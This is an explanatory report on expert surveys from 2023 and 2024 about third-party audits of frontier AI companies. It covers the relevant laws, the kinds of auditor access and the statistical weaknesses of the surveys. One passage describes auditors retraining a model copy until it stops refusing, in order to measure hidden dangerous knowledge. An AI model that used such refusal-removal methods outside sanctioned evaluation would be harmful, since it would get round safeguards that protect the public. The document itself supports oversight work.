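# What expert surveys say about the priorities and feasibility of frontier AI auditing

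## What a frontier AI audit is and how expert opinion on it is measured

In a frontier AI audit, an outside body examines a leading AI company's systems, its claims about their safety or the way it manages their risks. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have asked AI scientists, policy specialists and working auditors which forms of outside scrutiny these companies should accept, how well each would work and whether anyone can carry it out. The samples are small and the questions differ between surveys. "Audit" also covers several activities, so comparing the answers requires first sorting out the terms.

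The experts' answers matter more in late 2026 than when most of them were given, because legislators have begun to require audits by law. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and yearly independent audits of large developers start a year later. California and New York require companies to publish a safety framework, a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, but do not require an audit. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits nationwide and stop states from imposing their own audit duties. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among those the bill is meant to displace.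 OpenAI backed the audit requirement in September, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported. The bill was then still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Frontier AI and third-party audits

There are two common ways to decide which systems count as frontier AI. One is based on performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a 48-author proposal for how to audit these systems, counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of standard tests. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing, once the best models are more than a year ahead of it.

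Legislators decide which models to cover by the amount of computation used in training. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and so does the FRONTIER Act. Both limit the audit requirement to companies above a certain size, which in the Illinois text means more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brundage and colleagues prefer to use performance because it bears more directly on risk. Counting operations is practical because a company can calculate the total before anyone tests the model, but a very efficient training run could produce one of the best models in the world and still fall below the legal threshold.

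"Audit" is the more slippery word. Bogen, in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on work that covered what the speaker put at hundreds of assessment efforts, complained that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (attacking or probing a system to find its faults) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for quite different activities. The vocabulary of Brundage and colleagues is more orderly:

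- Evaluation is any measurement or analysis of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Someone who puts 500 virology questions to a model and counts the correct answers has done an evaluation.
- Verification means confirming whether a particular claim is true. If a company states how much computing power it used to train a model, a verifier might compare that figure with the records of its data centres.
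- An audit can include both. A qualified party goes systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims, in order to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

From here on, a third-party audit means an assessment of a company's AI systems, claims or practices by an outside body, against a standard or a stated claim. The virology test on its own would not qualify, because nobody has set an acceptable score. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" more narrowly, to mean rigorous work with deep access to non-public information. An expert who agreed in a 2023 survey that companies should accept third-party audits may have had in mind something much lighter than what Brundage and colleagues described three years later.

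Audits also differ in the standard they apply. The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would check whether a company complies with its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could in principle pass. For the largest developers, the bill adds a separate, government-licensed body to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A respondent could reasonably support one of these reviews and think the other unworkable, and a survey item that mentions only "audits" would not capture that difference.

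Bogen sorts assessments by how specific they are and by how independent the assessor is. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of automated hiring tools, is near the specific end because the auditor computes a fixed measure of bias. This makes tools easy to compare but is a poor way to find forms of discrimination that nobody thought to measure. Open-ended red teaming before a release tends to be better at finding unexpected problems, but its results are harder to compare.

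### What auditors examine and what they may see

A model audit examines the AI model itself, mainly by testing what it can and will do. For example, an auditor might have a model try to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. A governance audit examines how the company makes and enforces its safety decisions: who has the authority to stop a release, what evidence that person receives, and whether anyone has ever used that authority. The Illinois audits focus mainly on governance. The engrossed text requires the auditor to report in detail on the company's internal controls, including whether the company has put senior people in charge of them and given those people real power.

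Testing a model can't replace examining the company that built it, or vice versa. A model may do well on every test while the company guards its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so badly that a thief could copy them, or while staff use a more capable version that no outside tester has seen. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole. Some companies also have immaculate paperwork but a flawed product, I suspect more often in industries with long audit traditions.

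In an internal audit, a team that sits inside the company but is independent of management checks how the company manages risk and reports to the board. This differs from a third-party audit, though the methods are often the same. Bogen rates internal audit teams as moderately independent, the same as outside firms whose contracts limit what they may disclose. The most independent assessors have no contract with the company, but they usually have the least access. To keep paid outside auditors honest, the Illinois text bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result.

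What an auditor may see and use goes by the name of access, and it comes in three main kinds.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send a model questions and read its replies. For example, the auditor might ask for help with a poison in a thousand different wordings and count the refusals. Most outside evaluations used black-box access as of January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

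White-box access includes the model's internal workings. An auditor who has the weights can retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests, then test how much information about poisons it can provide, which the original model's refusals would not reveal.

Governance audits depend on a separate kind of access, to company documents and staff. An auditor might read the minutes of the meeting where executives approved a release and compare them with the test results available that day.

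Companies worry that giving auditors wider access will leak trade secrets or help attackers. Illinois requires the company to hand over everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but the company may impose security and confidentiality rules, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The engrossed text mentions reading on the company's premises and limits on taking notes. How much an auditor saw also affects how much to trust the findings, which is part of the idea behind the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose.

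### How an expert survey works

Nobody keeps a register of experts on AI auditing, so researchers cannot sample them at random. They instead invite people whose expertise seems relevant, which gives a purposive sample. The results describe the people who answered, and researchers cannot use a margin of error to generalise them to experts as a whole. A sample with many staff of AI safety organisations may well produce different answers from one with many company lawyers.

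Suppose researchers invite 120 people to take a survey and 48 reply. The response rate is 40 per cent, and the results may be skewed if the 72 who did not reply hold different views, which is called non-response bias. The 48 read a statement such as "AI companies should commission third-party model audits before releasing a new model" and mark their view on a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers, usually five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To calculate an average, the researchers convert the answers to numbers from -2 to 2, with zero for "neither agree nor disagree".

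Here is an invented set of replies:

| Answer | Score | People | Score × people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree | -1 | 3 | -3 |
| Strongly disagree | -2 | 1 | -2 |
| I don't know | none | 2 | none |

The scores add up to 53, which gives a mean of 1.15 across the 46 people who gave an opinion, a little above "somewhat agree". Those who agree make up 83 per cent of the 46, or 79 per cent of all 48, so the percentage depends on whether people who gave no opinion are counted.

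The mean can also mislead. It is zero both when everyone is neutral and when half the sample strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees. It treats the step from "neither" to "somewhat agree" as equal to the step from "somewhat" to "strongly", though respondents may not see them that way. In a sample of 46, one person switching from one end of the scale to the other would move the mean by almost 0.09, so a small gap between two practices is weak evidence that experts prefer one to the other. Some people also tend to agree with statements whatever their content (acquiescence), which can raise every score on the list.

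### Four questions about the same practice

Even a carefully calculated mean reflects expert opinion only on the question the survey asked. Readers tend to confuse at least four questions: whether companies should adopt a practice, whether it would work, whether anyone can carry it out, and whether it should take priority over other measures.

A policy researcher might fill in a survey about a hypothetical practice in which each frontier AI company must give an outside inspector a permanent desk. From there, the inspector could read the records of every large training run while it is under way and publish a warning at any time.

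The researcher strongly agrees that companies should do this, because the public has a stake in what happens inside them and should have someone there. Questions about whether companies should adopt a practice measure support or importance, meaning how much the respondent thinks the practice matters.

The researcher rates the measure's likely effectiveness at the middle of the scale. Training records would show the size and length of a run but little about what the finished model will do, and a company determined to hide a run would leave it out of the records. Auditors in general have to establish that nothing important is missing, which Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. The researcher's rating is a judgment of perceived effectiveness, meaning how far an expert believes a measure would reduce a given risk. Agreement among experts, however strong, is not a measurement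 of how much the risk would actually fall.

Feasibility is harder to measure. The scheme is technically simple, since companies already keep such records, and an inspector would cost very little compared with a training run. But it looks close to hopeless politically, because the companies would fight it. If a survey asks only whether the practice is "feasible", each respondent has to choose which of these meanings to use, and two people with identical beliefs can give opposite answers.

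Surveys about research often ask about tractability instead of feasibility. Tractability is how much progress more work on a problem would bring. For example, hardware that could prove the size of a training run to an outsider without exposing trade secrets may not be feasible for an audit this year but may still be worth funding as research.

The researcher's first priority is to have outside teams test every model before release, because some teams already do that work and inspectors would take years to train. The answers so far don't show this preference, because a respondent can strongly agree with fifty practices in a row, and many will come close if the proposals are sensible. To measure priorities, survey designers have to make respondents choose, for instance by asking them to rank the practices, pick a top five or divide a fixed budget. Without such a question, readers tend to sort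 the practices by mean agreement and treat the order as a list of priorities, even though our researcher gave inspectors a 2, the same score as the tests the researcher wants first.

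## The 2023 survey of 51 experts on what AI companies should do

In spring 2023, seven researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 92 people to judge what leading AI companies should do to keep their systems safe. Fifty-one (55 per cent) responded. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports that respondents agreed, on average, with all 50 listed practices. Fifty of the 51 agreed that companies should commission third-party model audits. This is the best-known survey result on AI auditing, but it is easy to overinterpret.

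### Who answered

To choose their sample, the researchers listed the relevant sectors, then selected organisations within each sector and experts within each organisation. They then added some individuals who belonged to none of those organisations. They judged expertise by people's publications and jobs, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

Of the 51 respondents, 25 (49 per cent) worked at AI companies, the kind of company the questions were about. Academia and civil society (think tanks and nonprofits) had 13 each, and no one reported working in government. Some respondents named more than one sector, and the paper's figure of 43.9 per cent for AI companies is a share of the resulting 57 answers.

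Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of them listed Google DeepMind as their employer, one listed Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI or an audit firm. The named respondents also include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Toby Ord and several staff of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Most of the 33 work on AI risk, and few are likely to have carried out an audit.

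Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, and that the people who replied may differ from the 41 who did not. They suggest that later surveys include safety engineers and people from aviation or nuclear power. The Unjournal, an organisation that publishes evaluations of research, commissioned two reviewers, one of whom thought the sample might lean towards people already inclined to support strict safety rules (*Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety*).

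### Fifty statements in eleven minutes

The survey was open from 26 April to 8 May 2023. It began by defining artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and "AGI labs" as organisations with the stated goal of building AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also counted Microsoft and Meta because they did similar research. These were roughly the frontier AI companies at the time.

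Respondents then rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do on the five-point scale from -2 to 2, or chose "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory, and 36 to 39 people answered each of the 20 optional ones. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes. Someone who rated all 50 statements in that time spent at most about 13 seconds on each, since the survey also asked about gender, employer and missing practices. The answers are quick reactions to ideas that most respondents presumably already knew.

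Agreement with the survey's 50 statements was very high. The mean rating was 1.39, a little closer to "somewhat agree" than to "strongly agree". On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement, and only 4.5 per cent of all 2,285 ratings were negative. Disagreement was highest, at 16 per cent, for a rule against releasing models much more capable than any that already exist. The only statement without majority agreement was that companies should notify other AGI labs before deploying a powerful model; 42 per cent agreed, and most of the rest were neutral or didn't know.

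So many answers were at the top of the scale that the leading practices are hard to tell apart. Assessing risks before deployment averaged 1.90, testing for dangerous capabilities 1.88, model audits and restrictions on how people may use a powerful model 1.80 each, and external red teaming 1.76. Across all 51 respondents, model audits received 92 of a possible 102 points and red teaming received 90, a difference too small to show that experts in 2023 preferred audits to red teaming.

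### How experts rated different kinds of scrutiny

The table shows the statements closest to auditing, in order of mean agreement. Words in quotation marks are taken directly from the paper, and the rest is shortened from longer statements. The percentages include people who answered "I don't know", but the means don't.

| "AGI labs should…" | Answers | Agree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models" | 51 | 98% | 1.80 |
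| "commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" | 51 | 98% | 1.76 |
| "increase the level of external scrutiny in proportion to the capabilities of their models" | 51 | 94% | 1.58 |
| "publish the results or summaries of external scrutiny efforts", unless that would expose trade secrets or create serious risk | 38 | 89% | 1.42 |
| "commission third-party audits of their governance structures" | 37 | 86% | 1.34 |
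| "have an internal audit team" that checks risk management, is independent of senior management and reports to the board | 51 | 86% | 1.29 |
| "give independent researchers API access to deployed models" | 51 | 84% | 1.22 |
| "treat internal deployments", such as using a model to write code, "similarly to external deployments", with a risk assessment first | 36 | 78% | 0.97 |
| "allow researchers from other labs to scrutinize powerful models before deployment" | 39 | 59% | 0.72 |

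Respondents didn't have to choose between practices, so the table's order doesn't show their priorities. Some neighbouring rows are also too close to rank reliably. If one person had switched from one end of the scale to the other, internal audit could have placed above governance audits. The differences between the top, middle and bottom of the table are more reliable.

Companies were already doing the things in the top rows or had said they would. According to Schuett and colleagues, red teaming was common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by the time of the survey. OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party audits, and it had already let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4 for risky behaviour before release. Schuett and colleagues found no public sign, however, that any of the companies had an internal audit team. Many of the survey's statements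 also came from what companies did or planned to do. The second reviewer quoted by The Unjournal saw a possible bias in this, because company staff may have endorsed their own employers' practices. That can't explain the score for model audits, though, because company staff gave them 1.80, while academics and civil society each gave them 1.82.

Control over who does the checking may also help explain the ratings. In the top two rows the company hires its own reviewers, and lower down it has to let in people it did not hire. API access, which is black-box access through the company's servers, is the easiest kind for a company to give, yet it scored well below model audits, which could require far more of the company. But company staff, who had the most control to lose, rated both researcher access and scrutiny by other labs higher than everyone else did, which counts against this explanation.

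Scrutiny by other labs also drew the most uncertainty of any practice in the table, with seven of the 39 people who answered choosing "I don't know". Researchers at a rival lab may well understand a new model better than other outsiders would, but they are also the most able to profit from seeing it early.

The score for internal deployment matters more in practice than its low rank suggests, because a company can use a new model for months to write its own code before any customer sees it. The statement on model audits uses the phrase "before deploying", which could mean before staff start to use the model or only before the public does. Half of those who answered the internal deployment question only somewhat agreed that internal and public deployment deserve similar treatment, and 28 per cent strongly agreed. Many of the 50 people who supported model audits were probably thinking of public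 releases.

Publication had solid support, but the statement makes a wide exception for cases where openness would "unduly reveal proprietary information", and it does not specify who would decide when this applies. An expert who wanted full reports and one who would accept a one-page summary without the awkward parts could both have strongly agreed.

### Why governance audits scored below model audits

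The experts backed governance audits (1.34) less firmly than model audits (1.80), but the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 deal mainly with governance.

Only one person disagreed with model audits and only one with governance audits. Support for the two differed mostly in strength, with 84 per cent strongly agreeing that companies should commission model audits and 46 per cent strongly agreeing that they should commission governance audits.

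The two groups of respondents differed slightly because the statement on governance audits was optional and 14 people skipped it. That difference alone cannot explain the gap, because even if all 14 had answered and strongly agreed, the mean for governance audits would have risen only to about 1.53, well below 1.80.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that fewer people knew what a governance audit was. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since only two of the 37 people who answered chose "I don't know". By comparison, 13 of 51 chose it for enterprise risk management, a general method for handling risks across a company, and the researchers took this to mean that many had never heard of the method. But people unfamiliar with governance audits may have skipped the question, or chosen "somewhat agree" because an audit sounds like a good thing.

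The wording may also have contributed. The statement on model audits specifies that the auditor examines a powerful model before its deployment. The one on governance audits mentions only a company's "governance structures" and doesn't specify when the audit should happen. "Governance structures" could mean who sits on the board, how executives decide on a release, or the company's legal form. Some of these are much easier to audit than others, and for some it is not obvious what would count as failing.

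Respondents may also have thought that governance audits do less to prevent harm. A test can show that a model gives useful help with a weapon, while a review of committees and reporting lines addresses that danger only indirectly. The survey had no question about reasons, so its results can't distinguish this view from unfamiliarity with such audits or a reaction to the wording. A 2024 survey of 76 specialists came closer to measuring whether experts think such audits would reduce risk.

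Company resistance doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Company staff rated governance audits 1.30, between civil society (1.20) and academia (1.57), though each figure comes from at most 20 people. Resistance would better explain the ratings for internal audit, which were 1.12 from company staff, 1.36 from civil society and 1.73 from academics.

### Differences between sectors

Across all 50 statements, mean agreement was 1.54 among company staff, 1.36 among civil society and 1.16 among academics. Schuett and colleagues report that company staff differed significantly from each of the other two groups, and they take this to suggest that people closer to the technology support the practices more. In *New Survey*, their summary for a wider audience, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues repeat the finding under its own heading, which gives it much more weight than it deserves.

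The paper's comparison of company staff with academics miscounts the observations. It uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which takes every pair of one observation from each group and counts how often the first group's observation is higher. With 25 company staff and 13 academics, there are 325 pairs of people, so U cannot exceed 325, but the paper reports a U of 325,295. The analysis must have pooled all the ratings and treated each one as a separate observation, which turned 25 company employees into about 1,100 data points.

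Ratings from the same person are not independent. If a respondent tends to choose "strongly agree", the pooled test can count that one habit 50 times. The resulting p-value is far smaller than a sample of 38 people can justify. Comparing each person's average rating would have avoided this.

The paper also appears to contain plain errors. It reports a U of 1,106,715 for company staff against civil society, but U cannot exceed the number of pairs compared. Even with pooled ratings, there would be only 812,500 pairs if all 25 company staff and all 13 civil society respondents had rated every statement. The sector means also do not match the paper's own table of results by statement. The 50 figures for each group in that table average about 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academics slightly ahead of company staff. The paper does not explain the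 discrepancy, and without an explanation there is little reason to believe that company staff were the strongest supporters.

The survey also found no significant difference between sectors on any individual statement, but these tests could have detected only a very large difference. The groups were small, and running 50 tests requires a stricter threshold for each, or a few will come out significant by chance. The result is therefore not evidence that the sectors agreed.

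Some gaps between the groups on individual statements are big enough to be worth checking in a larger sample. Company staff rated scrutiny by other labs at 1.22, while academics rated it at 0.33 and civil society at 0.17. Company staff gave lower ratings than the others to pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36, against 1.91 in both other groups) and to notifying a government before deployment (0.55, against 1.45 for academics and 1.00 for civil society). On these figures, company staff were more comfortable with scrutiny by other labs than with obligations to government, but two or three different respondents in each group could have changed that result.

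The paper also looked for camps that cut across sectors, using a computer to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. The groups overlapped heavily, which gives no support to the idea of two or three opposed schools of thought within the sample.

### Agreement in principle

Schuett and colleagues say they deliberately kept their statements abstract, and they suspect that this raised agreement. The statement on model audits, for example, does not specify how much access the auditor gets, who pays, what standard applies or what happens if the model fails.

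The survey also gave no date by which companies should act, so some respondents may have taken "should" to mean in the next year or two, and others to mean when AGI is near. Respondents didn't have to explain their answers, so a low score could mean that they thought a practice was pointless, risky or impossible to carry out. The paper raises this possibility for the practice that scored lowest, notifying other labs before a deployment. If respondents gave it a low score because they thought it would never happen, then some scores reflect judgments of feasibility, even though the survey asked only what companies should do.

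They reply that high agreement on abstract statements is "a feature, not a bug". In their view, best practices develop in stages: companies experiment, some methods turn out to work, standards bodies write these down, and eventually some become law. A survey that finds which ideas have broad support helps early in that process, and others can then work out the details. This is a fair defence. A legislator in 2023 who wanted to know whether experts would take the idea of model audits seriously got a clear answer. The survey is much less help to someone drafting the audit requirement, because the disputes at that point are about access, cost and consequences.

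The Unjournal's reviewers raised this point in 2025. The Unjournal quotes one of them asking whether respondents would still support third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. One more statement on that would probably have been more informative than several of the 50 that nearly everyone endorsed. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025) notes that both reviewers still rated the paper highly, although the second had a minor conflict of interest.

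When asked what practices were missing from the list, respondents suggested 50 more. One wanted companies to agree on good practice for external auditing and red teaming. Another proposed auditing methods that protect private data. Others asked for whistleblower protection and internal review boards. Almost every suggestion came from only one person, so these are ideas for later surveys to test.

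### What participants thought stood in the way

The project came closest to addressing feasibility in a one-hour online workshop on 5 May 2023, while the survey was still open. The organisers invited the same 92 people, and 21 attended. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it. The organisers also reminded attendees to fill in the survey, so some may have answered after hearing the discussion.

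When asked what was blocking the creation of best practices, one participant suggested separating the obstacles to identifying good practices from the obstacles to getting companies to adopt them.

Much of the uncertainty about good practice concerned measurement. There were no agreed criteria for judging a model audit or a test for dangerous capabilities, and no agreed definitions of terms such as "AGI". The field was also changing quickly, while good practice takes several rounds of trial and error to develop. Participants disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive, which affects how much time there is for those rounds. The survey's main result was that almost all respondents wanted companies to commission model audits, but nobody had yet settled what such an audit should measure or what counted as passing.

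Most of the obstacles to adoption involved incentives. A company that accepts delays for safety may lose ground to one that doesn't, and each can justify moving quickly by arguing that a less responsible rival would otherwise develop the technology first. Participants also mentioned competition law, which may restrict cooperation between companies and so make it hard for labs to scrutinize each other. Liability was another concern, because a company that discloses a risk may be creating evidence for a later lawsuit against itself. A thorough audit makes that problem worse because it is meant to find and document such risks.

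Participants wanted an outside body to check whether companies kept to agreed practices, partly because such a body could voice concerns more freely, and some favoured binding regulation. Their open questions included how outsiders could examine a model without exposing sensitive information, and what lessons auditing in other industries offers for AI. Participants were not asked to rank the obstacles or judge which were solvable, and notes from a one-hour meeting cannot show how many of the 21 people shared each view.

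## The 2024 survey of 76 specialists on which measures would work

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would reduce four large-scale risks from general-purpose AI. This differs from asking whether AI companies should commission audits, since an expert could think they should and still doubt that audits would prevent much harm. Depending on the risk, between 62 and 87 per cent of respondents agreed that third-party audits before release would work, and almost two-thirds put them among the ten best measures. The study's figure of 98 per cent for respondents who thought audits feasible is easy to quote but means much less than it seems to.

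### Who answered

The researchers approached 303 people and got 76 responses, a rate of 25 per cent, less than half that of the 2023 survey. The respondents' expertise covered AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination and bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The 2024 group was broader than the 2023 one, in which most of the named respondents worked on AI risk. Someone who studies elections or power grids knows a lot about how harm happens there, but perhaps not much about how to test an AI model.

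Only six of the 52 people approached from industry answered, a response rate of about 12 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for everyone else. As a result, people from industry made up 17.2 per cent of those approached but 7.9 per cent of respondents. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, about half the respondents worked at AI companies.

The shortage of industry respondents probably did little to inflate support for audits. If people from industry had replied at the same rate as the others, there would have been eight or nine more of them. Even if nine more had replied and none had put audits in their top ten, 58 per cent of the enlarged sample would still have done so. It is also unlikely that all nine would have left audits out, because company staff in 2023 backed model audits about as strongly as academics did. The views of the 227 people of all kinds who did not reply are a greater source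 of uncertainty.

The shortage of industry respondents especially weakens the answers on feasibility. Company staff know how long it takes to give an outsider secure access to an unreleased model, and which requests would require engineers to build something new. The survey captures little of that knowledge because it had only six industry respondents, some of whom may have worked at companies that do not build frontier models.

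### From 37 measures to 27

Uuk and colleagues began with 37 measures and cut the list to 27 after a workshop. Rating 27 measures against four risks still took 108 judgments, more than twice as many as in the 2023 survey, so respondents may well have tired towards the end. The cut also limited the results, because respondents could not include the dropped measures in their top ten.

The four risks were harm to critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and discrimination. All are examples of what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks, which come from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely through society or the economy.

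The percentages for the outside-scrutiny measures all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 76. This suggests that every respondent rated those measures against every risk, including risks outside their own field. An expert on elections, for example, would also have judged what audits could do about biological weapons. The 87 per cent agreement on CBRN risks is therefore the opinion of the whole sample, and specialists in those risks may have thought differently.

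The survey's choice of risks is also dated. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments companies can follow to show they comply with the Act, prioritises CBRN risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control (humans losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system). *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts public test results under these four headings. The 2024 survey had no question about loss of control, so it can't show whether experts think audits would reduce that risk. It did cover discrimination, which is not one of the Code's four priorities.

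### Four kinds of outside scrutiny

Four of the 27 measures would let outsiders examine a company's models or its work on them:

- In a third-party pre-deployment audit, an outside body assesses the safety of a model before its release.
- In an external assessment of testing procedures, outsiders check how the company tests its own models.
- Vetted researcher access lets approved independent researchers study a company's models.
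- Advanced model access gives approved researchers more than an ordinary user gets, which moves them from black-box access towards white-box access.

An audit of a model differs from an assessment of the company's testing procedures. For example, a company might ask its new model 200 questions about making a toxin and conclude that the model is no help. An auditor would run separate tests on the model and reach an independent conclusion. Someone assessing the company's procedure would ask whether the 200 questions were hard enough, whether the testers had tried to get round the model's refusals, and whether they had tested the same version the company was about to release.

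The two access measures differ from both because they allow research without assigning it to anyone. Approved researchers can study whatever interests them and may miss the fault that matters most, whereas an auditor has to deliver a verdict by a set date.

The table gives the percentage of respondents who agreed that each measure would reduce each risk, and the percentage who put the measure in their top ten.

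| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN risks | Discrimination | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party pre-deployment audits | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| External assessment of testing procedures | 79% | 63% | 83% | 74% | 45% |
| Vetted researcher access | 71% | 68% | 72% | 76% | 36% |
| Advanced model access | 75% | 66% | 82% | 80% | 39% |

Most respondents thought that all four measures would help against all four risks. Many of the differences are small. For discrimination, for example, advanced access leads audits by one respondent, or 1.3 percentage points.

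External assessment of testing procedures came within five points of audits on every risk. This is weak evidence against one explanation for why governance audits had less support in 2023, which is that experts thought reviewing a company would prevent less harm than testing its model. But testing is the part of a company's safety work closest to the model, so the result may not apply to an audit of who sits on the board.

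### Why audits scored higher for weapons than for elections

Sixty-six of the 76 respondents agreed that audits would reduce CBRN risks, and 47 agreed that they would reduce risks to democratic processes. So at least 19 people agreed about CBRN risks but not about democratic processes. The 29 who did not agree about democratic processes include anyone who was neutral, didn't know or thought audits were not feasible, so they did not all think that audits would fail there.

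All four measures scored lowest on democratic processes, so part of the drop is not specific to audits. Respondents seem to have been less hopeful about that risk in general. But the drop was largest for audits, whose rating for democratic processes was 20 points below their average for the other three risks, compared with 16 points for external assessment of testing, 13 for advanced access and 5 for vetted researcher access. Audits had the highest rating of the four measures against CBRN risks and the lowest against risks to democracy, where vetted researcher access had the highest. The top and bottom ratings on democracy differed by five respondents, so that order could easily have been different. It is clearer that audits lost the 11-person lead over vetted researcher access that they had on CBRN risks.

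The most likely explanation is that auditors can learn more about weapons risks before a release. To test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, for example, an auditor could give the model to one group of chemistry students and a search engine to another, ask both groups for a written plan with the dangerous details left out, and have chemists grade the plans. The test is imperfect because writing a plan is not the same as making a weapon, but the auditor would learn something about the model that will still be true after release.

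Harm to an election is harder to assess. The auditor could measure how persuasive the model is by asking voters for their opinions before and after they talk to it. But whether the model would damage an election also depends on how many people use it, what social media companies do about fake accounts, and whether rival campaigns respond using similar models, none of which the auditor can observe before release.

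*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar line in its review of how AI companies and outsiders report on social impacts. Some properties, such as offensive content or energy use, belong to the model and can be assessed without knowing how people will use it. Effects on trust, inequality or the concentration of authority depend on deployment, and the review excludes them. It also excludes the evaluations that groups such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR carry out in cooperation with companies, because these focus on other areas, such as biosecurity. A respondent in 2024 who knew about such cooperative testing could picture an audit for biological risks quite easily, but would have had fewer examples to draw on for elections.

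Discrimination also depends on how people use a model, yet 79 per cent thought that audits would reduce it. Auditors can measure some of it in advance. For example, they can give a model a thousand job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name and see whether its recommendations change. Reuel and colleagues count bias among the properties worth testing in the model itself, even though its full effects appear only in use. An audit's rating seems to depend on whether a test before release can give some useful warning.

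The number of available tests does not explain how audits scored in the survey. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted about 195,000 questions from public AI tests by the risks in the EU's Code. Some 88.2 per cent related to harmful manipulation, the category closest to democratic processes, and only 1.7 per cent to CBRN risks. If having more questions made a risk easier to audit, audits should have scored better on democracy than on weapons.

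But the 88.2 per cent comes almost entirely from questions about hallucination (confidently giving false information) and bias. A model that gets the capital of Australia wrong is unreliable, but that reveals very little about whether a propagandist could use it to swing a vote. Only 17 questions in the whole collection dealt directly with CBRN capabilities. People who write good tests of weapons knowledge have an obvious reason not to publish them, so a count of public questions probably understates what an auditor could use. The figures give reason to doubt that good public tests for weapons risks already exist, but they do not show that election risks are easier to audit.

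Timing may also have influenced the ratings. If a company publishes the weights of a model that can help build a weapon, it cannot get them back, so a check before release may be the only useful one. Damage to public trust usually builds up over months or years, giving researchers time to notice it and companies time to change the product. That would help explain why vetted researcher access held up better than audits on democratic processes, if respondents imagined researchers studying a model already in use. In written comments that support this reading, some respondents warned that audits are badly suited to risks that develop slowly or that arise from interactions among many systems and institutions rather than from any single model.

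### What happened when respondents had to choose

Uuk and colleagues also asked respondents to choose the ten best measures from the 27. If everyone chose ten, the average measure would appear on 37 per cent of the lists, so that is the natural baseline.

Audits appeared on 49 of the 76 lists (64 per cent), far above the average. Uuk and colleagues name audits as one of three measures that stood out across the whole survey, along with pre-release risk assessments and the sharing of safety incident reports. External assessment of testing procedures appeared on 45 per cent of the lists, somewhat above average.

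The two access measures fell back to roughly the average, with 39 per cent of experts choosing advanced access and 36 per cent choosing vetted researcher access. The fall is most striking for advanced access, because its average agreement across the four risks was 76 per cent, almost the same as the 77 per cent for audits. When experts had to choose, 49 chose audits and 30 chose advanced access.

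The figure for access may be low partly because an audit already includes access, so respondents who had chosen audits may have seen no need to use another of their ten choices on it. If so, the low figure does not mean that experts thought auditors could manage without access, and a company would be wrong to cite it in support of black-box audits.

The two access measures may also have divided their supporters. Twenty-seven people chose vetted access and 30 chose advanced access. The number who chose at least one kind of researcher access could be from 30, if everyone who chose vetted access also chose advanced access, to 57, if nobody chose both. The higher figure would put access ahead of audits, but the published totals don't show how many people chose both. Audits reached 64 per cent even though they too shared support with a similar measure, external assessment of testing.

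Alternatively, respondents may have thought that access does less on its own, because its effect depends on researchers having the time, money and interest to use it, and on someone acting on what they find. This would fit a sample that agreed access was useful but preferred measures that end in a decision.

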